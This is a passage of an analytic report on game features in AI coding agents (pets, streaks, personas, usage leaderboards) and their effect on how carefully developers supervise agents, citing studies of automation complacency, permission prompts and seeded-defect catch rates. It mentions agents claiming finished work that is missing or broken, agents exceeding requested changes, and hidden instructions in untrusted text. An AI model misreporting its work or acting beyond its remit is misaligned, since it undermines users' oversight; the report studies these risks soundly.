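# Gamification of AI coding agents and its effect on how closely users supervise them

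## Coding agents, the work of supervising them, and their game features

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out software tasks by itself. It reads and edits files, runs commands and reports back. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the agent mode of GitHub Copilot are among the most widely used. Use of coding agents has grown quickly. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026) cites a 2025 survey by the programmers' site Stack Overflow in which 31% of developers said they used AI agents, and a smaller follow-up in April 2026 in which 59% did.

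Coding agents make mistakes, so their users have to supervise them. Supervision is whatever a user does to notice and correct those mistakes, including approving or refusing the agent's actions, reading its changes, testing the result and interrupting it halfway. Some makers of these tools have also added animated pets, rarity tiers, usage streaks or a choice of personalities. This is gamification, the use of game elements such as points, streaks, collectibles and characters in something that is not a game. Codex, for example, shows programmers how long their usage streak has run.

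Nobody appears to have tested directly whether such features change how carefully people check what the agents do. A direct test would give all users the same agent and the same planted errors, and show a pet on the screen to half of them. Without one, any answer has to draw on research into automation, trust, rewards and code review, much of which did not involve coding agents.

### From request to finished change

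Suppose a developer who maintains a web shop asks an agent to add a button that exports the customer list as a spreadsheet. The agent searches the project for the page that shows the list, reads the files behind it and proposes a plan, which the developer approves. The agent edits three files, then stops to ask for permission to install a package that writes spreadsheets, and the developer says yes. It finishes the edits, runs the project's tests, fixes one that fails and reports that the button works. The developer looks over the changed lines, clicks the button a few times and merges the change into the shared code.

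That short session had five points at which the developer could supervise: the plan, the permission prompt, the running work, the changed code and the tests. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, observed 19 experienced developers to see what people do at such points. Each developer worked on a task from their own project for up to about 40 minutes, using their usual agent and thinking aloud, and then drew a diagram of how they had supervised it. The researchers began with the engineer Thomas Sheridan's scheme for supervising autopilots and industrial robots, which has the stages Plan, Teach, Monitor, Intervene and Learn. It fitted only partly, and they ended up with seven stages: Plan, Monitor, Wait, Review, Teach, Manual Fix and Update Assets.

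Mistakes are easiest to correct in the plan, since no code exists yet. One participant usually wrote down the situation, the criteria for success and the things to watch out for. Sheridan's operators first planned and then translated the plan into commands, but a coding agent can act on the plan directly, which is why another participant said that "the planning itself was the teaching." Some participants revised the plan several times with the agent's help before letting it start work.

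While working, the agent may show the user a permission prompt, which asks for approval before it takes an action, as it did before installing the spreadsheet package. Users can also turn on auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking each time. In Claude Code's version, called auto mode, a classifier judges the agent's actions in the user's place. Settings like these determine which actions the user is asked about, and the rules behind them change from week to week. The Claude Code release notes (Anthropic, 2026) list a change of 30 October that stops users from approving a recently blocked action if they cannot read it in full, for instance because the terminal window is too short. A change of 9 November removed permission prompts for the tool calls that mods, a kind of add-on, make themselves, even where the user has written a rule that asks for a prompt. Rules that forbid an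 action outright still apply.

Participants in the study by Park and colleagues sometimes watched the agent run, reading its reasoning, commands and file changes as they appeared and stopping it when something looked badly wrong. At other times, because many agents can run for a long time without help, they instructed another agent, did other work or, in one case, looked at YouTube. They insisted that this was different from monitoring, so the researchers made it a separate stage called Wait. Several of the pets described below are meant for this stage.

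The developers then reviewed the changed code. Programmers usually read it as a diff, a listing of the lines that the agent added and removed. Sheridan had included this review in monitoring, but the developers treated it as separate work. One explained that a plan never includes everything its writer wants, so the agent guesses the rest, and developers discover those guesses only in review. When developers found a fault, they either told the agent what to fix (Teach) or fixed it themselves because that was quicker (Manual Fix), and then reviewed the code again. A few also added the lesson to a file of standing instructions for the agent's next task (Update Assets).

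Tests are the fifth point, and in practice they overlap with review. An automated test is a small program that runs part of the code and compares the result with the expected one. It catches only what its author thought of. If the new export button drops every customer who has no telephone number, but all the customers in the shop's test data have one, every test passes and the error reaches the shop. An error that the available automatic checks do not reveal is a silent defect. Only a person who reads the code or tries the feature with some imagination will find it. To measure how often people find such errors, researchers plant some on purpose, which are called seeded defects. The share of defects that a reviewer finds and resolves is the catch rate.

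Developers talk about some of these stages far more than others. Park and colleagues also collected 102 long discussions from Reddit, and marked 1,114 passages about supervision in the first 30 they coded. Review accounted for 366 of these passages, planning for 204, waiting for 74 and monitoring for 73. The threads were chosen because they had a lot of discussion, and the counts don't measure how much time developers spend on each stage. But they do suggest that developers have less to say about watching an agent run than about any other part of the job except fixing things by hand.

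### Checking actions and checking code

A diff shows the agent's changes to the code, but not the other actions it took while working. For example, while trying to fix a failing test, the web shop's agent might open a file of passwords or run a clean-up command that empties the table of recent orders. The diff would show only forty lines of code for an export button, and a reviewer could read every line and find nothing wrong.

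Wu and colleagues built their study around this difference. In August and September 2026 they surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and asked separately about reviewing code and about approving actions. The actions included reading secrets, opening customer data, changing the configuration of live systems, running destructive commands and connecting to outside services. They also warn that an agent that reads untrusted text, such as a web page, can follow instructions hidden in it.

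The two checks also differ in timing. A developer approves an action before it happens and reviews code after the agent has written it. Rejecting a bad diff takes some time, but it doesn't restore the orders that the agent has already deleted. Developers who read code carefully are not necessarily careful with approval prompts, since the two habits were largely separate in the survey.

More developers say they interrupt an agent because its work is going wrong than because it is doing something dangerous. Respondents could tick several reasons, and 65% ticked that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, 54% that it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 51% that it had changed more than they had requested. Only 35% ticked that it had involved files it should not touch, and 34% a risky or destructive command. These answers rely on the memory of volunteers,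 mostly in the United States. They may also reflect how often each problem comes up, since an agent probably misreads a request far more often than it tries to wipe a disk. Still, a game feature could make people slower to notice a dangerous command without making them slower to notice an agent on the wrong track, so a study would need to measure both.

### Complacency, bias and calibration

Research on automation has three terms for how people go wrong, or right, when a machine does most of the work.

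Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less than its actual failure rate warrants. By this definition, a developer who never checks an agent's spelling corrections may be reasonable, but one whose agent breaks something in one task out of ten is complacent if they let it run unwatched all afternoon after two good weeks. It is easy to become complacent because a run of good results is weaker evidence than it feels. If failures are independent, an agent that fails one time in ten still has about a 35% chance (0.9^10) of completing ten tasks without a failure.

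Automation bias means following an automated system's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. For example, an agent reports that it found and fixed a fault in the code that reads dates, and the developer closes the ticket without opening that code. The developer has paid attention to the agent's report but has not checked the work. Such reports are often wrong. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 41% of developers said they often met agents that claimed to have finished while parts were missing or broken.

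Trust calibration is how well a person's trust in a system matches its reliability. If an agent writes good documentation nearly every time but botches one in three database changes, a well-calibrated user skims the documentation and reads the database changes line by line. Someone who reads both line by line is miscalibrated and wastes hours on the documentation. More checking is therefore not always better supervision. A game feature that made people trust their agent more could be an improvement if they had trusted it too little before.

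### Claude Code's /buddy

On 1 April 2026, Anthropic added a command called /buddy to Claude Code. *Week 14* (2026), the company's digest of that week's changes, describes it in one line among smaller items as a way to "hatch a small creature that watches you code." Claudefa.st's *Claude Buddy* reports that it was an April Fools' surprise that leaked a day early. It describes the creature as a pet like the Tamagotchi, the 1990s keychain toy, with hats, rare "shiny" variants and scores for qualities such as chaos and snark.

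The most exact account is *BUDDY*, an undated technical summary. It lists 18 pet species. Eleven are real animals, such as the owl, goose, snail and axolotl, and the other seven are a dragon, ghost, robot, cactus, mushroom, blob and "chonk." Each pet belongs to one of five rarity tiers, and the top tier has a 1% chance. A separate roll gives each pet a 1% chance of being shiny, so the chance of getting a shiny pet of the top tier is 1 in 10,000.

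| Tier | Chance | Expected number in 10,000 accounts | Of these, shiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 60% | 6,000 | 60 |
| Uncommon | 25% | 2,500 | 25 |
| Rare | 10% | 1,000 | 10 |
| Epic | 4% | 400 | 4 |
| Legendary | 1% | 100 | 1 |

In a company with 500 developers, about five would have a Legendary pet, and the chance that anyone had a shiny one would be just under 5%.

Odds like these come from gacha games, named after Japanese capsule-toy machines, in which players pay or play for repeated draws. /buddy had similar odds but no repeated draws. The program combined the user's account ID with a fixed piece of text and turned the result into a number, which it fed to a random number generator. The same account therefore always got the same species, rarity, eyes, hat and scores, however much the user coded. *BUDDY* lists the hat among the traits fixed by the account ID, although claudefa.st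 refers to hat "unlocks," which suggests that users could earn them.

The pet's name and personality were not fixed. Claude, the language model behind Claude Code, wrote them to go with the pet's scores, so a pet with high wisdom was calm, while one with high chaos was talkative. A persona is a name, character or manner of speaking that someone gives to an agent or to a figure shown beside it. Here the persona belonged to the pet, and the agent that edited the files was the same whichever pet a user had.

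Anthropic later removed /buddy, which some of its users regretted. The company's release notes for the first ten days of November 2026 list no new pet.

### Codex: pets, streaks and a choice of tone

OpenAI's pets arrived a month after Anthropic's and have lasted longer. Hall (2026), in *Lil Finder Guy pet was the gateway*, dates them to the start of May 2026. According to Engadget's *OpenAI introduces AI-generated pets for its Codex app*, the feature launched with eight built-in pets and a command for generating others with AI, and OpenAI offered a prize of 30 days of ChatGPT Pro, a paid plan, for each of its ten favorite custom pets. Users soon made several versions of Clippy, the paper clip that used to offer help in Microsoft Office.

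A Codex pet has a practical function, which /buddy did not have in these accounts. It floats above other windows, and OpenAI's *Codex app settings* explains that it reflects whether Codex is running, waiting for input or ready for review, with a short line about progress. A user who is reading mail can see that the agent has stopped and needs an answer. This makes it a status pet, an animated character that shows whether an agent is working, waiting for the user or finished. In the documentation's example of a progress line, the same bubble conveys both the status and the pet's persona: "I found a tiny loose thread in settings. Want me to tug it?"

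Codex also keeps a profile of each user, which records streaks, the user's longest task, peak tokens and lifetime tokens. Tokens are the small units of text, often pieces of words, that language models read and write. On consumer plans, users can save some of these figures as a card and share it. A separate menu on eligible plans offers rewards for inviting friends or coworkers. Running the agent longer raises the figures in the profile, but reading its diff line by line doesn't, unless the user asks the agent to explain the diff and so uses more tokens. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise Edu release notes* list rankings of users and accepted lines of code among the Codex statistics that administrators can see, and these provide most of what a company would need for a leaderboard.

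Finally, users can set Codex's tone by choosing Friendly, Pragmatic or None as its default personality. None turns the personality instructions off. Unlike a pet's appearance, this setting affects the agent itself, or at least how it words its messages. These include its progress reports and its summary of the finished work, which a hurried user may read instead of the code.

### Late 2026, and the agents that followed

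OpenAI's *Moving to the new ChatGPT desktop app* describes an update that turns the Codex app into a new ChatGPT desktop app with Codex as one of its parts. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex* still describes Codex as the place to write or debug code, run tests and commands, and review changes. The new app keeps the pets and the choice of tone. In *simonw/pedalican*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) reports that he switched on a pet by accident in July and then had Codex make another, a pelican on a bicycle that brings him updates on his tasks. The technology site KOCPC gives instructions for showing and hiding the pet in the merged app. A beginners' guide from OpenAI's online academy covers the friendly or direct tone, then the on-screen avatar, and then advises new users to keep their permissions conservative.

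Anthropic removed the creature but kept the status display, in two forms. The first is Claude Desktop Buddy, an open-source design published in late April 2026 for a small desk device that connects to Claude's desktop app by Bluetooth. CNX Software's *Anthropic’s open-source Claude Desktop Buddy* (2026) reports that the device shows permission prompts beside an animated pet and lets the user approve or deny each action with a physical button. The second, agent view, has no character. Anthropic (2026) introduced it in a mid-May digest as a single screen that lists every Claude Code session and shows which are running, which are blocked on the user and which are done. Agent view gives nearly the same information as a Codex pet, but in plain text, so comparing the two would be a natural way to measure what the pet adds.

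Other agents have followed, including Nous Research's Hermes, whose pets are off by default. Nous Research's *Pets* calls them "purely cosmetic," which is true in the sense that they don't affect the agent's behavior. But the pet runs when the agent is using a tool, waves when a turn ends cleanly, and holds a waiting pose while an approval prompt is open. It also gives off floating hearts when the user types "good bot" or "thank you." The wave means only that the agent stopped without an error, so the pet would still wave if the customers without telephone numbers were missing from the spreadsheet.

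Independent developers have made pets that work across agents. In *Giving my AI coding agents a face with Agent Buddy*, Wahlin (2026) describes running several agents and repeatedly wondering which were still working, which had finished and which needed him. He built Agent Buddy, a character that appears on the desktop or on a small device. It combines the sessions of up to six agents into one state and signals a pending approval by tilting its head and showing an amber question mark. Bianchi's *Apocalypse Mascots*, current in November 2026, is a free set of monsters inspired by the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft. The monster grows as the user hands more to the agent. It gains eyes when the agent reads files, hands when it edits them, and more features when it uses the shell (the program that runs typed commands), the open web, other apps or further copies of itself, while a caption keeps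 a tally.

The fashion for desktop pets extends beyond programming. *AI 시대 다시 주목받는 '데스크톱 펫'* (김, 2026), an article in South Korea's *Electronic Times*, describes the pets as changing from creatures that users had to look after into displays of what an AI is doing, though users still have to feed the example in the news, a pet from the Chinese company Tencent.

### Four kinds of feature

"Gamification" is too broad a term to argue about usefully here, because it covers both a picture of a duck wearing a hat and a ranking that a manager can read. It is more useful to sort the features by what they reward or show, which we can test by asking what has to happen before the picture changes or the score goes up.

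| Kind | What changes the picture or the score | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Decoration | Chance, or the user's taste | /buddy's species, rarity and hat; the look of a Codex pet; Codex's personalities |
| Usage reward | The user runs the agent more | Codex streaks, lifetime tokens and profile cards; rankings of users by activity |
| Status display | The agent starts, stops or needs the user | The states of Codex and Hermes pets; Agent Buddy; Claude Desktop Buddy; agent view, without a character |
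| Checking reward | The user reviews the agent's work or finds an error in it | None of the features above |

A usage reward is a streak, badge, rank or prize that a user earns by using an agent more. A checking reward is a point, badge or prize that a user earns by reviewing an agent's work or finding its errors.

These categories apply to functions rather than whole products, because one product can fall under two of them. A Codex pet's shape is decoration, for example, while its "waiting for input" state is status. A decorative feature carries no information about the agent's work and gives no credit for any particular behavior, but it may still affect users. Hall credits a pet with drawing him into building his own Mac apps with Codex, and a friendly tone might alter how a user reads a report.

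Bianchi's monster is the hardest to classify because, by the test above, it is both a status display and a usage reward. It shows what the agent has had access to, which a diff leaves out, and a user who sees it grow a new limb might well ask why the agent needed the web. But it also gets bigger and stranger as the user grants more access, so a user who wants to see its next form has a reason to grant more. Which of the two functions matters more would depend on the user.

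The last row of the table is empty for now. A badge for catching a silent defect would belong there, as would a point for rejecting a permission prompt that should be refused. Codex's "ready for review" comes closest, but it only signals that a review is due. Users get no extra reward for reading the whole diff instead of merging it unread.

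## Three views of what game features do to supervision

Few people have argued about pets and streaks specifically. Most of the relevant arguments are about related topics, such as company leaderboards, chatbots or badly designed permission prompts. They support three conclusions: that game features weaken supervision, that they make no important difference, and that they can strengthen it. Someone can consistently hold different views about different features, for example that leaderboards do harm, hats do nothing and a status pet helps.

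### The features weaken supervision

The most specific warning is about usage rewards. In early 2026, some technology companies began ranking employees by the number of tokens they used, which became known as tokenmaxxing. Conaway (2026) argued against the practice in *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing*, written for DORA, a research program that has studied software teams for more than a decade.

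Conaway's argument starts from Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. Token counts measure what goes into the work, so they are easy to inflate. Conaway cites reports of developers who set agents to work on nonsense projects to stay above the company average. This is wasteful but probably has little effect on supervision, since nobody will use the code. On real projects, however, Conaway thinks developers under pressure to maximize output are likely to become more willing to accept poor AI-generated code "without rigorous review." Conaway gives no measurements to support this prediction.

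Leaderboards that rank developers by token use can be expected to reduce supervision because review takes time. Suppose an agent needs ten minutes to write a change and a careful review takes thirty. A developer who works on one change at a time and reviews each one carefully finishes 12 in an eight-hour day. A colleague who skims each change for two minutes finishes 40, uses more than three times as many tokens, and ranks higher on the leaderboard.

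*Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding* (Thomas, 2026) describes a harsher version, in which managers set quotas for the share of code that AI must write and employees who miss them risk a poor performance review. These quotas are barely a game, but they create the same incentive.

Conaway does grant that leaderboards give hesitant developers a low-stakes reason to try agents. In DORA's own research, about 30% of developers trusted AI output only a little or not at all, and some of them may trust it too little. Conaway suggests measuring usage by team, application or use case instead of by person. That would take some pressure off individuals, but it still wouldn't give anyone credit for reviewing.

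A different worry is that giving an agent a character will lead people to trust it for its manner rather than its record. *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), a study of a chatbot with a configurable personality, found that participants reported more trust in automation after using it. It concludes that human-like features increase engagement and trust, but also foster "misplaced trust." However, the study compared participants' trust with their own trust beforehand, and a chatbot that worked well without a personality might have raised it too.

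The broadest argument is about how pleasant, undemanding tools affect the people who supervise them. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising agents wears away the abilities that supervision requires, or in their words, "oversight degrades the overseer." They start from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 point that the more an automated system does by itself, the less practice its operators get and the less able they are to step in when it fails. A developer whose agent has written all the date-handling code for a year slowly loses a sense of how such code fails, but still has to notice when it does.

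Mitchell and colleagues think the design of current agents makes this worse. Users have to approve one prompt after another while following plans, commands and reasoning that appear faster than they can read, so they take shortcuts, such as assuming the agent will do what its plan says. An agent's agreeable manner encourages these shortcuts. Here the paper draws on *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026), which contrasts chatbots with older tools that left some of the thinking to the user. Spreadsheet users can inspect the formulas, and search engine users have to compare several sources, but a chatbot gives one finished answer. The two papers share an author, Avijit Ghosh, so neither independently supports the other, and the chatbot paper is mainly about general-purpose assistants.

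The last step in the argument is about training. Companies commonly train models on human feedback and judge agents partly by how users respond to them. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training can reward smooth writing, and agents will produce more confident summaries and plans that are easier to skim. Even less will then catch users' attention. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and don't show that it has happened with any company's agent.

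They also answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorize an action in the middle of a plan, and that agents are changing faster than people can get used to them. This is a good reason to think that adapting will be harder, but it doesn't establish that people will fail to adapt.

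The paper's argument is about agents in general, but it might be extended to pets as follows. When an agent finishes, the developer ought to open the diff, but a cheerful character with a one-line report makes that a pleasant moment to start the next task instead. OpenAI says the Codex pet lets users "glance at what changed without reopening the thread," which is meant as a convenience. But the details are in the thread, so someone worried about supervision would want users to reopen it.

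### The features make no difference that matters

Willison, who gets updates from Codex through a pelican, has written that he no longer reviews every line of code his agents write, even for production. He attributed this to the agents becoming more reliable, not to the pelican. The blog post *Faulty Towers, vibe sickness, and the vibe bobsled* compares this with a rule he had stated only about a year earlier, that he wouldn't commit code he couldn't explain to somebody else.

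The view that game features make no difference to supervision relies mainly on Willison's explanation, and he is one programmer. The view is also an inference, because its supporting evidence comes from work on prompts and code review. This work suggests that users skim because agents are usually right and there is so much to approve. If so, users were already skimming before the pets arrived, and removing the pets wouldn't change that.

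Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. In an experiment that the company commissioned, paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, while the classifier behind auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. If a virtual pet were so distracting that people missed every dangerous command, about 14 more in every 100 would get through. Handing the decision to the classifier would stop about 75 more in every 100 than the testers did. A month of safety work would therefore be better spent on the classifier than on the pet.

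Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it was announcing auto mode as the new default. The comparison also covers only commands. The classifier checks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment, so it would not flag an export that left out every customer without a telephone number. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

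Code review seems to suffer from repetition as well. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), a study of people who review pull requests (proposed code changes) from agents, found that most reviewers whose habits shifted noticeably came to approve more. It suggests rotating reviewers, showing them how their approval rates have changed alongside later defects, and auditing anyone with a long run of consecutive approvals. Codex, by contrast, shows a usage streak as an achievement.

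Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, blame permission design. A single request to reorganize a program's login code can set off dozens of prompts, they write, and users turn into "OK-button machines." Users usually escape the prompts by clicking "always allow," which widens the agent's permissions, and only two of the 21 systems they examined let users narrow them again. They propose automatically approving low-risk actions, such as reading a file already in the project, and prompting users only for riskier ones, such as commands that modify system files. They also propose letting users narrow an agent's permissions during a session.

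Wang and colleagues, however, argue against leaving the whole job to a classifier, because an attacker who can mislead the agent may also be able to mislead the model that guards it, and because only the user knows what the user wants. As of April 2026, they had found no production system that relied on a model to check actions against the user's intent. That finding has been out of date since August, when Anthropic made auto mode the default, but their argument may still hold.

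Other proposals aim to make checking easier. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) recommends that agents show whatever makes their work easiest to judge, such as a picture of a web page or a note on how a data program handled missing values. In the web shop, a note that 212 customers had no telephone number and were missing from the spreadsheet would help the user check the work more than any mascot would. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents. Eleven preferred check-ins at key milestones, and another two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened.

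The argument that game features make no difference is strongest for the constant small prompts. It is weaker for plans, because users of Claude Code reject 39% of those, according to Anthropic. People who reject that many plans are presumably reading them, so a distracting or overly reassuring character could make their review worse. A catch rate of 13.6% also leaves plenty of room for improvement, so the argument has to show that pets can't supply what users lack. A pet can show a developer that a command is waiting, but usually not that the command is dangerous.

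### The features can strengthen supervision

The hopeful view is partly that game features help users notice when an agent needs them. A status pet can alert a developer who is busy elsewhere that the agent is waiting for an answer. The timing may matter, because someone who finds the agent's question only after lunch has forgotten the details of the task and may be tempted just to say yes.

Hongkiat's *Codex Pets* defends the feature in roughly these terms. It calls the pets "ambient UI," meaning a part of the interface that stays at the edge of the user's vision, and argues that without them users can easily miss that an agent is stuck or waiting for permission. It concedes that a pet "will not replace good review habits." The article therefore claims that pets help users keep track of agents, and the further claim that users will then check the work better is this report's reconstruction.

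Research on such displays gives the idea some support. *Sidekick* (2026), which concerns agents that operate a computer's screen, draws on earlier work in which these displays let people monitor one thing in the background while concentrating on another. *Calm Agent* (2026) cites work that connects awareness at the edge of attention with opportunities for closer inspection. It also uses SEEV, a model of visual attention with four factors: how noticeable something is (salience), how much effort it takes to look at it, how likely it is to show something new (expectancy), and how much the information matters to the task (value).

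A status pet does well on the first two factors, since it is animated and already on the screen. Expectancy depends on its behavior. If the pet moves only when the agent's state changes, each movement gives the user new information. If it also dances, makes jokes and comments on the weather, users will learn that most of its movements mean nothing. By this reasoning, a duller pet would be a better aid to supervision, which conflicts with the aim of making it fun.

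Making permission prompts less disruptive might also help. In *Claude Desktop Buddy*, the builder of one of the desk devices that show these prompts complains that the usual routine of clicking over to the computer, reading the request, answering it and going back "breaks flow." As CNX Software points out, the device's buttons let users answer without returning to the screen. A developer who finds prompts less annoying has less reason to turn on auto-approval. But pressing a button on the device is also easier than finding out what the command would do.

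The other half of the hopeful view is that game features could reward checking. Many of the ideas for this come from Mitchell and colleagues, although their main argument is against the hopeful view. They want companies to drop targets that discourage scrutiny, such as maximizing output, and to reward high-quality oversight. They also suggest planting defects in an agent's output. A company could turn this into a game by giving points to teams that catch the defects, but Mitchell and colleagues don't propose that. They would use missed errors to trigger a break, a change of task or more training. They warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that Goodhart's law applies to it too.

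Whether supervision can be made enjoyable is an open question in design research. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) examines what would help people who oversee AI systems be "effective, motivated and engaged." In its workshops, participants who discussed AI grading of tests liked the idea of catching points that the system had awarded unjustly. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to make a game of finding errors. However, participants also liked concentrating on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade. Software users with the same preference might miss defects that cause no obvious failure, since these may well be in the tedious parts of the code.

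### What each view predicts

The table gives a reconstruction of what each view predicts if some users have a game feature and others use the same agent without it. "Interruptions" are occasions when the user stops the agent.

| View | Catch rate | Reading time | Auto-approval | Interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The features weaken supervision | Falls | Falls | Rises | Fewer, and later |
| They make no difference that matters | About the same | About the same | About the same | About the same |
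| They can strengthen supervision | Rises | Rises for risky changes | Falls for risky actions | Earlier, and more often justified |

The catch rate matters most because the other measures are easy to misread. A user may read for longer because a pet keeps distracting them, and more auto-approval need not mean less supervision. Wu and colleagues cite usage records showing that experienced Claude Code users used auto-approval more often than others but also interrupted the agent more often.

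The view that game features make "no difference that matters" needs a numerical threshold for what matters. If reviewers find 40 of 100 seeded defects without a status pet and 39 with one, most people would dismiss the difference, but they might not if the software controls a medical pump. Testing several features together can also hide their separate effects. Codex has both usage streaks and a status pet. If the streaks lowered the catch rate by five percentage points and the pet raised it by five, a study of the two together would find no effect.

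### Where the views part

Five disputed points separate the views.

1. What drives checking now? If the reliability of agents and the number of prompts explain nearly all of it, game features have little left to influence. But *Waypoint* (2026), which notes that reviewers approve more as they see more of agents' work, adds that checking is still "sensitive to interface design." General carefulness doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, since 61% of the careful code reviewers surveyed by Wu and colleagues often approved some kind of action without looking closely.

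2. Do characters change how much people rely on an agent? Users may say that they trust a friendly agent more and still read its diffs exactly as before. The worry about personas requires a change in what people do, beyond what they report on a questionnaire.

3. Do usage rewards displace checking? They do if running the agent and reviewing its work compete for the same hours, as in the example of the two developers. A streak that takes one small task a day to maintain might displace almost nothing, and a leaderboard might mainly affect people who had hardly used agents before.

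4. Do status displays lead to inspection? A developer who sees that the pet is ready for review can open the diff, or can take the pet's word that all is well and carry on with the mail. Everyone agrees that the display makes the agent's state easier to see. The disagreement is over what users do next.

5. Can a company reward checking without people faking it? Points for review comments would invite trivial comments, and points for rejecting permission prompts would invite refusals of harmless ones. Planted errors are harder to fake because the company knows where they are, but reviewers might learn to recognize the planted ones and stop looking for the rest.

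## How carefully users check coding agents, and what drives it

Psychologists measured automation complacency in the laboratory long before coding agents existed. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft for four 30-minute sessions. The participants did a tracking task, which stood in for steering, and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants had to catch themselves.

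For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. When participants also had other work to do, those with the constant routine were substantially worse at catching its failures after about 20 minutes than those with the changeable one. When monitoring was their only task, participants caught failures very efficiently, and the type of routine made no difference.

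Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explain both complacency and automation bias largely by where people direct their attention. Someone steering an aircraft has to correct its course constantly and soon sees it drift if they neglect this. Checking the automated systems they also monitor usually shows nothing new, and skipping a check usually has no consequences. They will therefore check those systems less and less often, unless the automation gives them a reason to keep looking, such as performance that drops every so often. Parasuraman and Manzey add that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not cure it. Training and instructions also do not prevent automation bias.

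A developer who answers mail while an agent works is in much the same position as the participants who had to steer and manage fuel. The comparison is limited because a developer can look straight at a faulty line of code and miss the fault. In the simulator, people with nothing else to do caught nearly everything they needed to, so catching problems there was mostly a matter of looking.

### Thirty-six programmers and 71 silent defects

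In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured how often that happens. They first interviewed 12 regular AI users, one of whom said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." They then gave 36 people who knew at least basic Python six short programming tasks each, with a coding agent that edited the file directly. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In another two it failed the supplied tests, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two it passed the tests but contained a silent defect. Participants' code had to pass the tests before they could submit it, and the instructions warned them that the tests covered only basic functionality.

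One task was to add up a member's charges, which could be approved, refunded or cancelled. The agent's code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Rerunning the example from the task description might well not reveal this, and even a careful test of a cancelled charge wouldn't. But a participant who entered an approved charge of $50 and a refund of $50 would see a balance of $50 instead of $0.

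Participants found and fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. The researchers also traced how far each attempt got, and most of the 43 misses came from people who had done some checking of their own.

| What the participant did | Missed defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required tests | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible fault other than the real one | 5 |
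| Produced evidence of the fault but did not recognize it | 5 |
| Recognized the fault but did not fix it | 4 |

The 23 general checks included rerunning an existing example and asking the agent to "check" its own code. Such checks look like supervision in a log, but they were unlikely to expose these defects. An interface that only got people to check more often might lead to more of these general checks.

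In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed a defect, they still rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative. The sixteen people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated their thoroughness an average of 0.93 points higher, on a five-point scale, for the task where they caught it. Asking developers how carefully they checked the code may therefore be more useful than asking whether they are sure it works, at least when comparing a person's answers with their own earlier ones.

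Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. The longer time includes the work of fixing the defect, so the difference doesn't show that slower checking works better. The share of time without typing is slightly better evidence. It was 62% when participants resolved the defect and 43% when they missed it, which is consistent with people stopping to read and think.

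Participants with more skill in Python resolved more of the silent defects. Beginners resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so people evidently don't learn to find an agent's mistakes just by using agents a lot. Since the skill that helped was programming, this gives some support to Mitchell and colleagues' worry that delegating work weakens the skills needed to supervise it.

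### A visible failure, and then a success

One participant in the early interviews said an AI's invented citation had "snapped me out of it." The experiment tested whether a visible failure has that effect. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a task with failing tests, but 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between.

If this is right, one success is enough to undo the extra care people take after a failure. But only six people were in the group with the gap, and their 9% catch rate is surprisingly low. Participants who met the silent defect before that round's visible failure resolved it 39% of the time, so if the effect of a failure simply wore off, the catch rate should fall back to about 39%. Perhaps a failure followed by a success leaves people more relaxed than they were to begin with, but more likely these six people had bad luck or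 were weaker at the task. The result is only suggestive, as Dissanayake and colleagues say.

A larger change came midway through the session, after participants saw which of their solutions to the first three tasks had worked. Their catch rate rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to check beyond the required tests, which over 90% did in both rounds, but they recognized the defects much more often. One participant said that failing a task they thought they had passed made them suspect a trap. This suggests that feedback may improve supervision, but the study had no comparison group that didn't see the results, so practice could explain some of the improvement.

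The 39% figure depends heavily on the defect, so it can't be taken as the catch rate for coding agents in general. Participants resolved 75% of the defects in the billing task but only 8% in another. The work was also short and had no real customers. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and didn't seem to deserve much effort.

Skipping a check can be reasonable. Suppose an agent leaves a silent defect in one change out of 20, and a ten-minute review finds 40% of these defects. A developer then spends an average of 500 minutes on review, more than a working day, for each defect found. That much review is worthwhile for a payment system but not for a script that someone will run once. As agents become more reliable, each check finds fewer defects on average, so some decline in checking is reasonable, and a low catch rate alone doesn't prove complacency.

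### Trying the app instead of reading the code

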